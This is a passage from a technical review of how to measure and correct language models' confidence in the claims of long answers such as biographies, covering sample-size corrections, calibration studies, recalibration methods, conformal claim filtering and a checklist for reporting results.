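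n_eff = n / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 claims, 20 per answer, and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the claims give about as much precision as 208 independent ones. If 80% of them are true, the 95% margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent claims.

Adding more claims from the same biographies hardly helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of repeated ratings of one item can never exceed 1/ρ. The same limit applies to claims from one biography, which here count as at most five independent claims, however long the biography is.

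| Biographies | Claims in each | Total claims | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 227 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but a plausible one. In the example with famous and obscure people, the accuracies of 90% and 50% alone produce a correlation of 0.19. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies how often language models name individual people, reports a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, tripled after accounting for the grouping by passage.

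For a calibration test, the relevant correlation is that of confidence minus correctness. If the model gives 0.9 to claims about famous people and 0.5 to claims about other people, its confidence accounts for the difference between people, and the correlation falls to about zero. If it gives 0.7 to everything, the correlation stays at 0.19. The same biographies can therefore provide different amounts of evidence about two confidence methods.

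### Resampling whole prompts

The formula for the effective sample size applies to averages, not to the ECE or AUROC. For these, the tester can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to see how much a result varies. In this test, the tester draws 50 people at random with replacement. Each time Sugeno is drawn, the sample includes his whole biography and the matching short and multiple-choice questions. The tester recalculates every measure, and every difference between formats, for each of several thousand draws and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

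Resampling individual claims instead would make the intervals too narrow. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling individual responses made the intervals about a third too narrow. If the test includes several prompts about the same person, the tester should resample people rather than prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole groups.

Even this method can be too optimistic when there are few groups. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated classifiers with about 90% accuracy on texts by different people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from resampling whole people contained the true value only 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then each person's texts raised this to 94.7%. Both versions added an artificial person with one correctly classified text and one misclassified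 text to stabilise the results. Anglin tested proportions such as accuracy, so intervals for AUROC could behave differently.

Comparing the same facts also reduces the number a tester needs. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions, and the method works equally well for two formats. If dᵢ is the change in confidence minus correctness for fact i, and d̄ is its average over all n facts, the standard error of d̄ is

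SE = (1/n) · √[Σ over answers (Σ over facts in the answer (dᵢ − d̄))²]

The models in SLAQ, the paired test by ul Islam and colleagues, were right in one format and wrong in the other on roughly a quarter of the facts. At that rate, and with accuracy around 45%, a study would need about 750 independent facts, each asked in both formats, to detect a 5-point drop in accuracy with 80% power. With different facts in each format, it would need about 1,550 per format. Grouping the facts into biographies raises both numbers, though probably less for the paired design, because differences between people partly cancel out.

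### Confidence in long outputs with exact answers

Amit and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of confidence within long outputs. They tested over 50 models on SALT, their set of long tasks that a program can grade exactly, and scored single items, such as one number in a matrix, and whole lines, such as a matrix row.

Confidence was clearly worse at ranking single items than at ranking lines. Within the same answer, the AUROC for single items was mostly between 0.45 and 0.7, so for many models the scores were barely better than chance at locating an error. The researchers don't have a full explanation. A line's score combines more tokens, which may make it less noisy. Strict grading by position may also contribute, because when a model skips one item, later items can count as wrong even though the model has good reason to be confident in them.

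Calibration differed less between items and lines. Single items had a slightly lower ECE on average, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two of the six tasks. These figures are for rescaled scores, and some of the rescaling used labelled outputs from the same task, so they don't show that the raw scores were well calibrated. The ECE of the raw average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of the output to over 0.5 near the end.

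Token probabilities gave better calibration and ranking than stated confidence or P(True). This may not hold for biographies, where token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording. Amit and colleagues didn't test sampling agreement, which did best in several comparisons on biographies.

#### Reasoning and accuracy

Reasoning models had better accuracy and ECE than otherwise similar models but a lower AUROC, though the size of this loss is uncertain. The paper's main text gives a relative drop of 23.3%, while an appendix gives a median drop of about 5%. An AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.54 with the first figure and 0.67 with the second. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step had a smaller effect in the same direction. A developer who sees a lower ECE after adding reasoning therefore can't assume the model has become better at identifying its own errors.

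Across models, the ECE fell as accuracy rose to about 60%, then increased at higher accuracies. Amit and colleagues suggest that higher accuracy causes overconfidence above that point, but only 16 models were that accurate. Rescaling the confidence scores could produce a similar pattern by itself. One of their methods centres each model's scores so that its mean confidence is close to 0.5, whatever its accuracy. A model that is right about half the time will then tend to have the lowest ECE, and more accurate models will look underconfident.

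#### Transfer to AIME and MMLU-Pro

Amit and colleagues also tested whether the confidence methods that worked best on SALT worked best elsewhere. They ranked eight token-probability methods by AUROC and by ECE, then compared the rankings with those on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When they scored SALT by line, the rank correlation with AIME was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro was weak.

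The agreement with AIME is encouraging but imprecise. For a single ranking of eight methods, a correlation of at least 0.68 in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Two of the eight methods are different forms of the same score and always produce the same AUROC. The correlations also depended heavily on how the researchers rescaled the scores.

The MMLU-Pro result is more relevant to someone who has only a multiple-choice test. Models' accuracy rankings on SALT and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.84, so multiple choice was a good guide to which models were accurate on long tasks. It was a poor guide to which confidence method to use. Neither comparison tested whether the size of the calibration error carried over.

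#### From exact items to prose

Exact grading removes the label errors that make results on biographies hard to interpret. SALT shows that confidence can rank the parts of a long answer poorly even without such errors. It also lets researchers compare the start of an output with the end.

Results on SALT don't show how large these problems are in biographies, because most SALT tasks require a model to calculate or copy something from the prompt, while a biography mainly requires it to recall facts from training. SALT also fixes what every item must be, so it can't test how models select facts. A within-answer AUROC of 0.6 on SALT is therefore a reason to measure within-answer AUROC in biographies, but it can't be used to estimate the result.

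### TriviaQA and biographies in one study

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues measured confidence on short questions and in biographies, using newer models than most earlier comparisons did. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one with a disputed answer. DeepSeek got nine of the remaining 99 wrong and Sonnet got eight wrong.

| Confidence measure | DeepSeek Flash, ECE / AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, ECE / AUROC |
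|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 / 0.956 | 0.048 / 0.937 |
| Stated in a separate reply | 0.133 / 0.920 | 0.075 / 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.064 / 0.765 | 0.144 / 0.790 |

Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, though the exact values are uncertain with so few errors. Agreement did worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers supported the error. Such an error has the highest possible agreement, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. With four of these among its nine errors, DeepSeek's AUROC can't exceed 0.78, and it reached 0.765.

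Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite order in biographies, where agreement ranked claims better than stated confidence for all five models. The best method may depend on the format, but the two studies also used different models, facts and numbers of samples. Testing both methods on the same facts in each format would help settle whether the format matters.

The study also shows why the confidence prompt has to be the same for both formats. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it stated its confidence with its answers, but when it judged them in a separate reply, its mean confidence was 0.776, about 13 points below its accuracy. A tester who used one method for the quiz and the other for the biographies could find a large difference between formats caused only by the change in method.

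Smaller changes in wording also affected confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either rephrased the question about its correctness or asked for the probability that it was wrong. Confidence in an answer changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. If a tester accepts claims above such a cutoff, a similar share could be accepted in one format and rejected in the other only because the prompts differ.

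#### Five contradicted claims

For the biographies, DeepSeek made five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each one. Sonnet compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence values, and the researchers checked every claim it marked as contradicted. They found 83 claims supported, five contradicted and 12 impossible to settle from the evidence.

Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, which is lower than DeepSeek's 0.956 on TriviaQA, but the difference isn't reliable. Only five claims were contradicted, so a different confidence for one of them could change the AUROC by up to 0.20. Five are also far too few to measure ranking within a biography, because each appears with at most four supported claims, which gives at most 20 pairs.

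The direction of the calibration gap depends on how the undecided claims are counted. Among the other 88, mean confidence was about 0.91 and accuracy was 94%, which makes the model slightly underconfident. Counting the undecided claims as false lowers accuracy to 83%, and the model would look overconfident by 8 points if mean confidence on those claims was also about 0.91.

At this study's error rate, collecting 100 false claims would take about 400 biographies. Even a study that large wouldn't isolate the effect of format, because the trivia questions and the biographies cover different facts. The model also wrote each biography as a list of separate claims, which is closer to a series of short answers than to ordinary prose.

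### Larger sets of paired questions

Larger sets of paired facts exist, but the studies that introduced them didn't measure confidence as a number. SLAQ has 3,000 facts in both formats but tests only accuracy. UNCLE, by Yang and colleagues, is several times larger but records only whether a model expressed doubt, which isn't enough to calculate an ECE.

Yang and colleagues compared whether models expressed doubt about the same fact in both formats, but the figures they report conflict with their main results. They report that Llama 3 (8B), after training on short answers, expressed doubt in both formats about 40.1% of the facts. In the main results, its rate of doubt in long answers was at most 13%, whether or not it knew the fact, so it can't have expressed doubt in both formats about more than 13% of them.

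UNCLE's questions would still suit the test described above, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers could use them to evaluate numerical confidence scores. A tester would need to write false options for the multiple-choice version and ask the model for its confidence in every answer. UNCLE covers 1,066 subjects with about four long questions each, so the bootstrap should resample whole subjects. The long questions each cover only a few facts, so the results would apply to a paragraph rather than a full biography.

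## Correcting confidence scores and filtering claims

If a model's confidence is too high in biographies, a tester can rescale the scores or delete claims that score below a cutoff. Rescaling is better for readers who want to know how far to trust each claim, and deleting for those who want a text without errors. Both methods need labelled answers, and quiz answers are a risky substitute for labelled biographies.

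### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and binning

Temperature scaling and the related Platt scaling change the log-odds of a confidence p, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), using the constants T, a and b:

temperature scaling: logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

Platt scaling: logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, but Platt scaling can move it. The tester chooses the constants that give the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled claims.

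Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct claims in its bin. If 300 labelled claims have scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and 210 of them are true, every later claim in that range gets a score of 0.70. Binning can correct an error of any shape, but it gives all the claims in a bin the same score, so it can no longer rank them.

### When the error rate changes

Suppose a model gets 80% of quiz answers right overall, and 85% of those with a certain confidence score. In the biographies it writes, only 60% of claims are right. If the score is equally good evidence in both formats, it raises the odds of being correct by the same factor in each.

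1. On the quiz, the odds before seeing the score are 0.80/0.20 = 4.
2. The odds after seeing it are 0.85/0.15 = 5.67, so the score multiplies the odds by 5.67/4 = 1.42.
3. In biographies, the odds before seeing the score are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
4. The odds after seeing it are 1.5 × 1.42 = 2.125, which is a probability of 2.125/3.125 = 0.68.

A map fitted on the quiz would still give 0.85, which is 17 points too high. The next table shows the same calculation for other scores.

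| Probability correct on the quiz | Probability correct in biographies | Overconfidence of the quiz map, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 23 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that true claims in biographies have the same distribution of scores as right quiz answers, and that false claims have the same distribution as wrong ones. Statisticians call this label shift. AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so if it differs between the two formats, the assumption is false. If the score carried no information in biographies, a claim with this score would be right 60% of the time, not 68%.

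When the assumption holds, the correction subtracts the same amount (0.98 in this example) from the log-odds of every score the quiz map produces. Platt scaling can do this through b, but temperature scaling can't.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests how well corrections transfer between tasks. Thirteen language models acted as judges and stated how likely another model's answer was to be correct. The eight tasks included mathematics, multiple choice and summaries. Platt scaling fitted on a different task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. Some of this difference may come from the method rather than the labels, since Platt scaling has an extra constant that can be fitted badly. Individual results are also noisy because each task had only 24 test answers.

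The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a weak guide to whether a correction would fail (correlation 0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). This is because calibration can differ even when accuracy is the same. Suppose half the claims in a text have a confidence score of 0.25 and half have 0.75. If 25% of the low-scoring claims and 75% of the high-scoring ones are true, calibration is perfect. If the percentages are swapped, overall accuracy is still 50%, but the calibration error is 0.50. The paper also proves that no correction can guarantee calibration without labels from the new task or an assumption about how the tasks are related.

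#### How many labelled biographies a refit needs

The odds correction requires only the accuracy in biographies. Estimating an accuracy of about 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 independent claims. If claims about the same person have a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, it takes about 90 biographies with 20 labelled claims each (about 1,800 labels) or about 130 with five each (about 660 labels). With either sample, the corrected value of 0.68 could still be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.72.

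Binning needs more data because it estimates a separate accuracy for each bin. Reaching the same precision in each of ten bins would require roughly 220 biographies with 20 claims each, if the claims are spread evenly over the bins. Testing the correction requires additional biographies that were not used to fit it.

Rougher corrections can work with fewer labels. *BAS* (2026) reports that relatively small labelled sets gave most of the improvement on SimpleQA, where each label comes from a separate question.

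### Corrections that fail for some people

A correction fitted on biographies can still be wrong for particular groups of people. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) generated biographies of 8,541 people with Llama 2 (7B) and Mistral (7B). They fitted corrections on 80% of the people, tested them on the rest, and measured the error separately in 77 overlapping groups based on attributes such as sex.

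The table shows Llama 2's results as typical gaps in percentage points, converted from average squared errors. The last column is for Platt scaling with group membership added to the formula.

| Score and claims tested | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Platt scaling with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, all claims | 56.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sampling agreement, worst group | 65.1 | 24.1 | 7.9 |
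| Self-rating from 1 to 5, all claims | 12.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Self-rating from 1 to 5, worst group | 25.8 | 25.9 | 8.5 |

Platt scaling almost removed the overall error in the self-ratings but did not reduce it in the worst group. Liu and Wu report that the squared error for sampling agreement was about 263 times as large in the worst group as overall, which makes the typical gap about 16 times as large. Adding group information reduced the gap to 8 points on people whose data weren't used to fit the correction, so most of the gap was real and not a chance result of small group size.

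### Recalibrating claims in short answers

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, apply temperature or Platt scaling to individual claims. Their method has five stages:

1. The model answers a question and, optionally, writes further sampled answers.
2. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words and replaces the pronouns.
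3. A verifier, such as another language model or a web search, assesses each claim.
4. The method combines this assessment with the share of samples that contain the claim, using a weight chosen for each model.
5. It rescales the result with constants fitted on separate questions and, where necessary, averages the claim scores into one for the whole answer.

The experiments used stated confidence as the assessment for the commercial models and DeepSeek-R1, and average token probability for the three small open-weight models. The seven baselines were answer probability with and without written reasoning, stated confidence, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and two earlier checking methods, HalluMeasure and LMvsLM.

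The table gives the ECE for five of the six models. It omits GPT-4, which has results only for some baselines. "Uncorrected" is the probability of the answer or, for DeepSeek-R1, the stated confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Claim-level method | TruthfulQA: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Claim-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
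| Mistral (7B) | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | – | 0.087 | 0.325 | – | 0.066 |

On TriviaQA, the claim-level method improved on the uncorrected score for only two of the five models. GPT-4o's result was excellent, but Qwen2.5 did better with ordinary temperature scaling.

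On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the method raised the ECE for four of the five models. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o confidently accepts false premises, and that a score based on its own confidence repeats the mistake.

But the paper's other figures don't fit this explanation. GPT-4o's error rate, averaged over all confidence cutoffs, was 0.002, although its scores ranked answers worse than chance. That is possible only if almost all of the roughly 400 test answers were graded correct. An ECE of 0.412 would then mean that confidence was far too low, not too high. The grading may have been too lenient, so the experiment is weak evidence about false premises.

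Abbasli and colleagues recommend active checking for such questions, for example with LMvsLM, in which one model cross-examines another. LMvsLM isn't dependable either, since its ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.112 for GPT-4o but 0.997 for Mistral.

Both test sets also consist of short-answer questions. The replies contained only about three to six claims on average, and several claims in a reply to a trivia question probably concern the same fact. The researchers fitted and tested their corrections on questions from the same set, so their results don't show whether the method works on a biography with thirty claims, or whether constants fitted on trivia would work for one.

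### Better numbers with the same ranking

GPT-4o's results on TriviaQA also show that a low ECE can be misleading. The claim-level method cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.006, but the AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and the Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.208. The confidence values matched accuracy more closely on average but became less useful for finding errors.

The claim-level method can change the ranking because it uses a different score. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive *a*, preserve the order of the claims, so an AUROC of 0.60 within a biography stays at 0.60. Adding group information, as Liu and Wu did, shifts the log-odds of every claim about a person by the same amount, so it can improve the ranking of claims across people but not within one biography.

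In an extreme example on short questions, *BAS* corrects confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a map that never reverses the order of two scores. This lowered the ECE on SimpleQA from between 60% and 90% to a few percent. A separate measure, which scores confidence by the decisions it would lead to, rose from −2.97 to only 0.02 for Llama 3.3 (70B). An ECE above 60% on these questions implies that most answers were wrong, so a calibrated score is low for most of them, and someone who relies on the corrected scores will avoid many errors but accept few answers.

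### Conformal filtering

Someone who wants to publish a biography may prefer to remove doubtful claims until the rest is probably free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to choose the cutoff, based on a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Collect n answers of the kind to be filtered, split them into claims, and label and score every claim.
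2. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none. Removing every claim up to this score would leave the answer free of errors.
3. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest.
4. To leave a share 1 − α of answers free of errors, take the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff, and have a language model join the remaining claims into a text.

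Suppose a tester has nine labelled biographies, and the highest-scoring false claims in each score 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93. For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.80. For a target of 90%, k is 9 and the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.93. The table applies both cutoffs to claims from the biography of the invented chemist Ilse Korvin.

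| Claim | Score | True? | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.98 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| She emigrated to Canada | 0.91 | Yes | Kept | Removed |
| She was Hungarian | 0.86 | Yes | Kept | Removed |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal | 0.78 | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| She received her doctorate in Graz | 0.66 | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| She received her doctorate in 1931 | 0.62 | No | Removed | Removed |
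| She won the medal in 1948 | 0.45 | Yes | Removed | Removed |

The filter removes the false date at both targets, along with three true claims at one target and five at the other. For a target of 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the filter has to remove every claim. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The guarantee follows from ranking all ten biographies by the score of each one's highest-scoring false claim. If the new biography is drawn in the same way as the nine labelled ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the cutoff removes all its false claims.

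The scores don't need to be calibrated, since only their order matters. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change which claims the filter keeps, because the cutoff moves along with the scores. With a poor score, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets, using half for calibration and half for testing in 1,000 random splits. For biographies, filtering raised the share of error-free answers from under a third to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The average across splits closely matched the target, but the standard deviation was about 9 points. The small test halves explain part of this variation, but even with unlimited test data, the standard deviation would be about 8 points when cutoffs are based on 25 answers. Calibrating on 100 answers would reduce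 it to 4.

#### New prompts have to resemble the old ones

A confidence cutoff that guarantees a low error rate for quiz answers doesn't guarantee the same rate for whole biographies, even if the scores work equally well in both formats. Suppose the cutoff leaves a 2% chance that any given claim is both false and retained. A quiz answer with one claim then has an error 2% of the time, while a biography with 25 independent claims has at least one error about 40% of the time.

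Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that smaller changes also matter. They tested models that received reference material, such as a person's Wikipedia page, with each request. When they chose cutoffs using GPT-4's claims instead of claims from the model under test, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

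#### An average over topics

The guarantee covers all prompts together, so errors can be more common on some topics than others. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered biographies failed more often for people whose Wikipedia pages had few views. Their version sets a different cutoff for each group, so it keeps more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

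In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues generated answers on eight topics with Gemma 3 (12B). They aimed for 80% of answers to be error-free. With the same cutoff for every topic, the share was 65% for artworks, 75% for biographies and 88% for films. They then trained a small network to predict from each prompt how strict the cutoff should be. This brought the share for every topic to between 78% and 81%, without giving the filter the prompt's topic.

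#### How much text is left

Adjusting the cutoff didn't preserve more text. In the same experiment, both versions removed about 81% of the correct claims and kept fewer than five claims per answer on average. Both versions computed their scores from token probabilities, and a better scoring method could preserve more text.

Cherian and colleagues filtered claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a target probability of 90%, a score based on sampling agreement kept 24% of the claims, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. They also let the target vary to keep most of the text. For one question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it with a weaker guarantee. Across many answers, the stated probabilities matched the actual success rates well. In the main biography experiments, the researchers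 allowed up to three false claims per text because their scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of none.

An empty answer counts as error-free, so the success rate alone can make a useless filter look good. Chen and colleagues therefore report how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how often those answers are correct.

#### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Deleting claims can also leave a text that no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this for chains of reasoning by requiring the remaining steps to be coherent as well as correct. The method requires information about which steps depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this may be unavailable in practice.

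Another risk is that the language model that rewrites the surviving claims into fluent prose can add new false ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids rewriting by adjusting how the model samples its original answer.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, provides a different guarantee by limiting the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. If every filtered description contained ten claims, one of them false, a 10% limit would be met even though every description had an error. This guarantee suits readers who can tolerate an occasional mistake but is too weak for a publisher who needs error-free text.

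### What a report on a model's confidence should state

The table lists what readers need in order to judge whether published confidence figures apply to the text in front of them.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, and whether it reasons before answering |
| Confidence | The method, the full prompt, and whether the model saw the claim alone or in context |
| Unit | Whether a score refers to an entity, a claim, a sentence or the whole answer |
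| Text | The kind of request, the topics, how the testers chose them, and the number of answers and claims |
| Labels | The evidence used, the error rates found in a human check, and results with undecided claims both left out and counted as false |
| Calibration | Accuracy, mean confidence, Brier score, and ECE with its binning rule |
| Ranking | AUROC over all claims and within answers |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling whole answers, or whole subjects if several answers share one |
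| Groups | The same results by topic, by how well known the subject is, and by position in the answer |
| Correction | The method, the number and format of the labelled answers used to fit it, and results before and after on new answers |
| Filtering | The exact promise, the target and achieved rates, the share of true claims kept, and the share of answers left empty |
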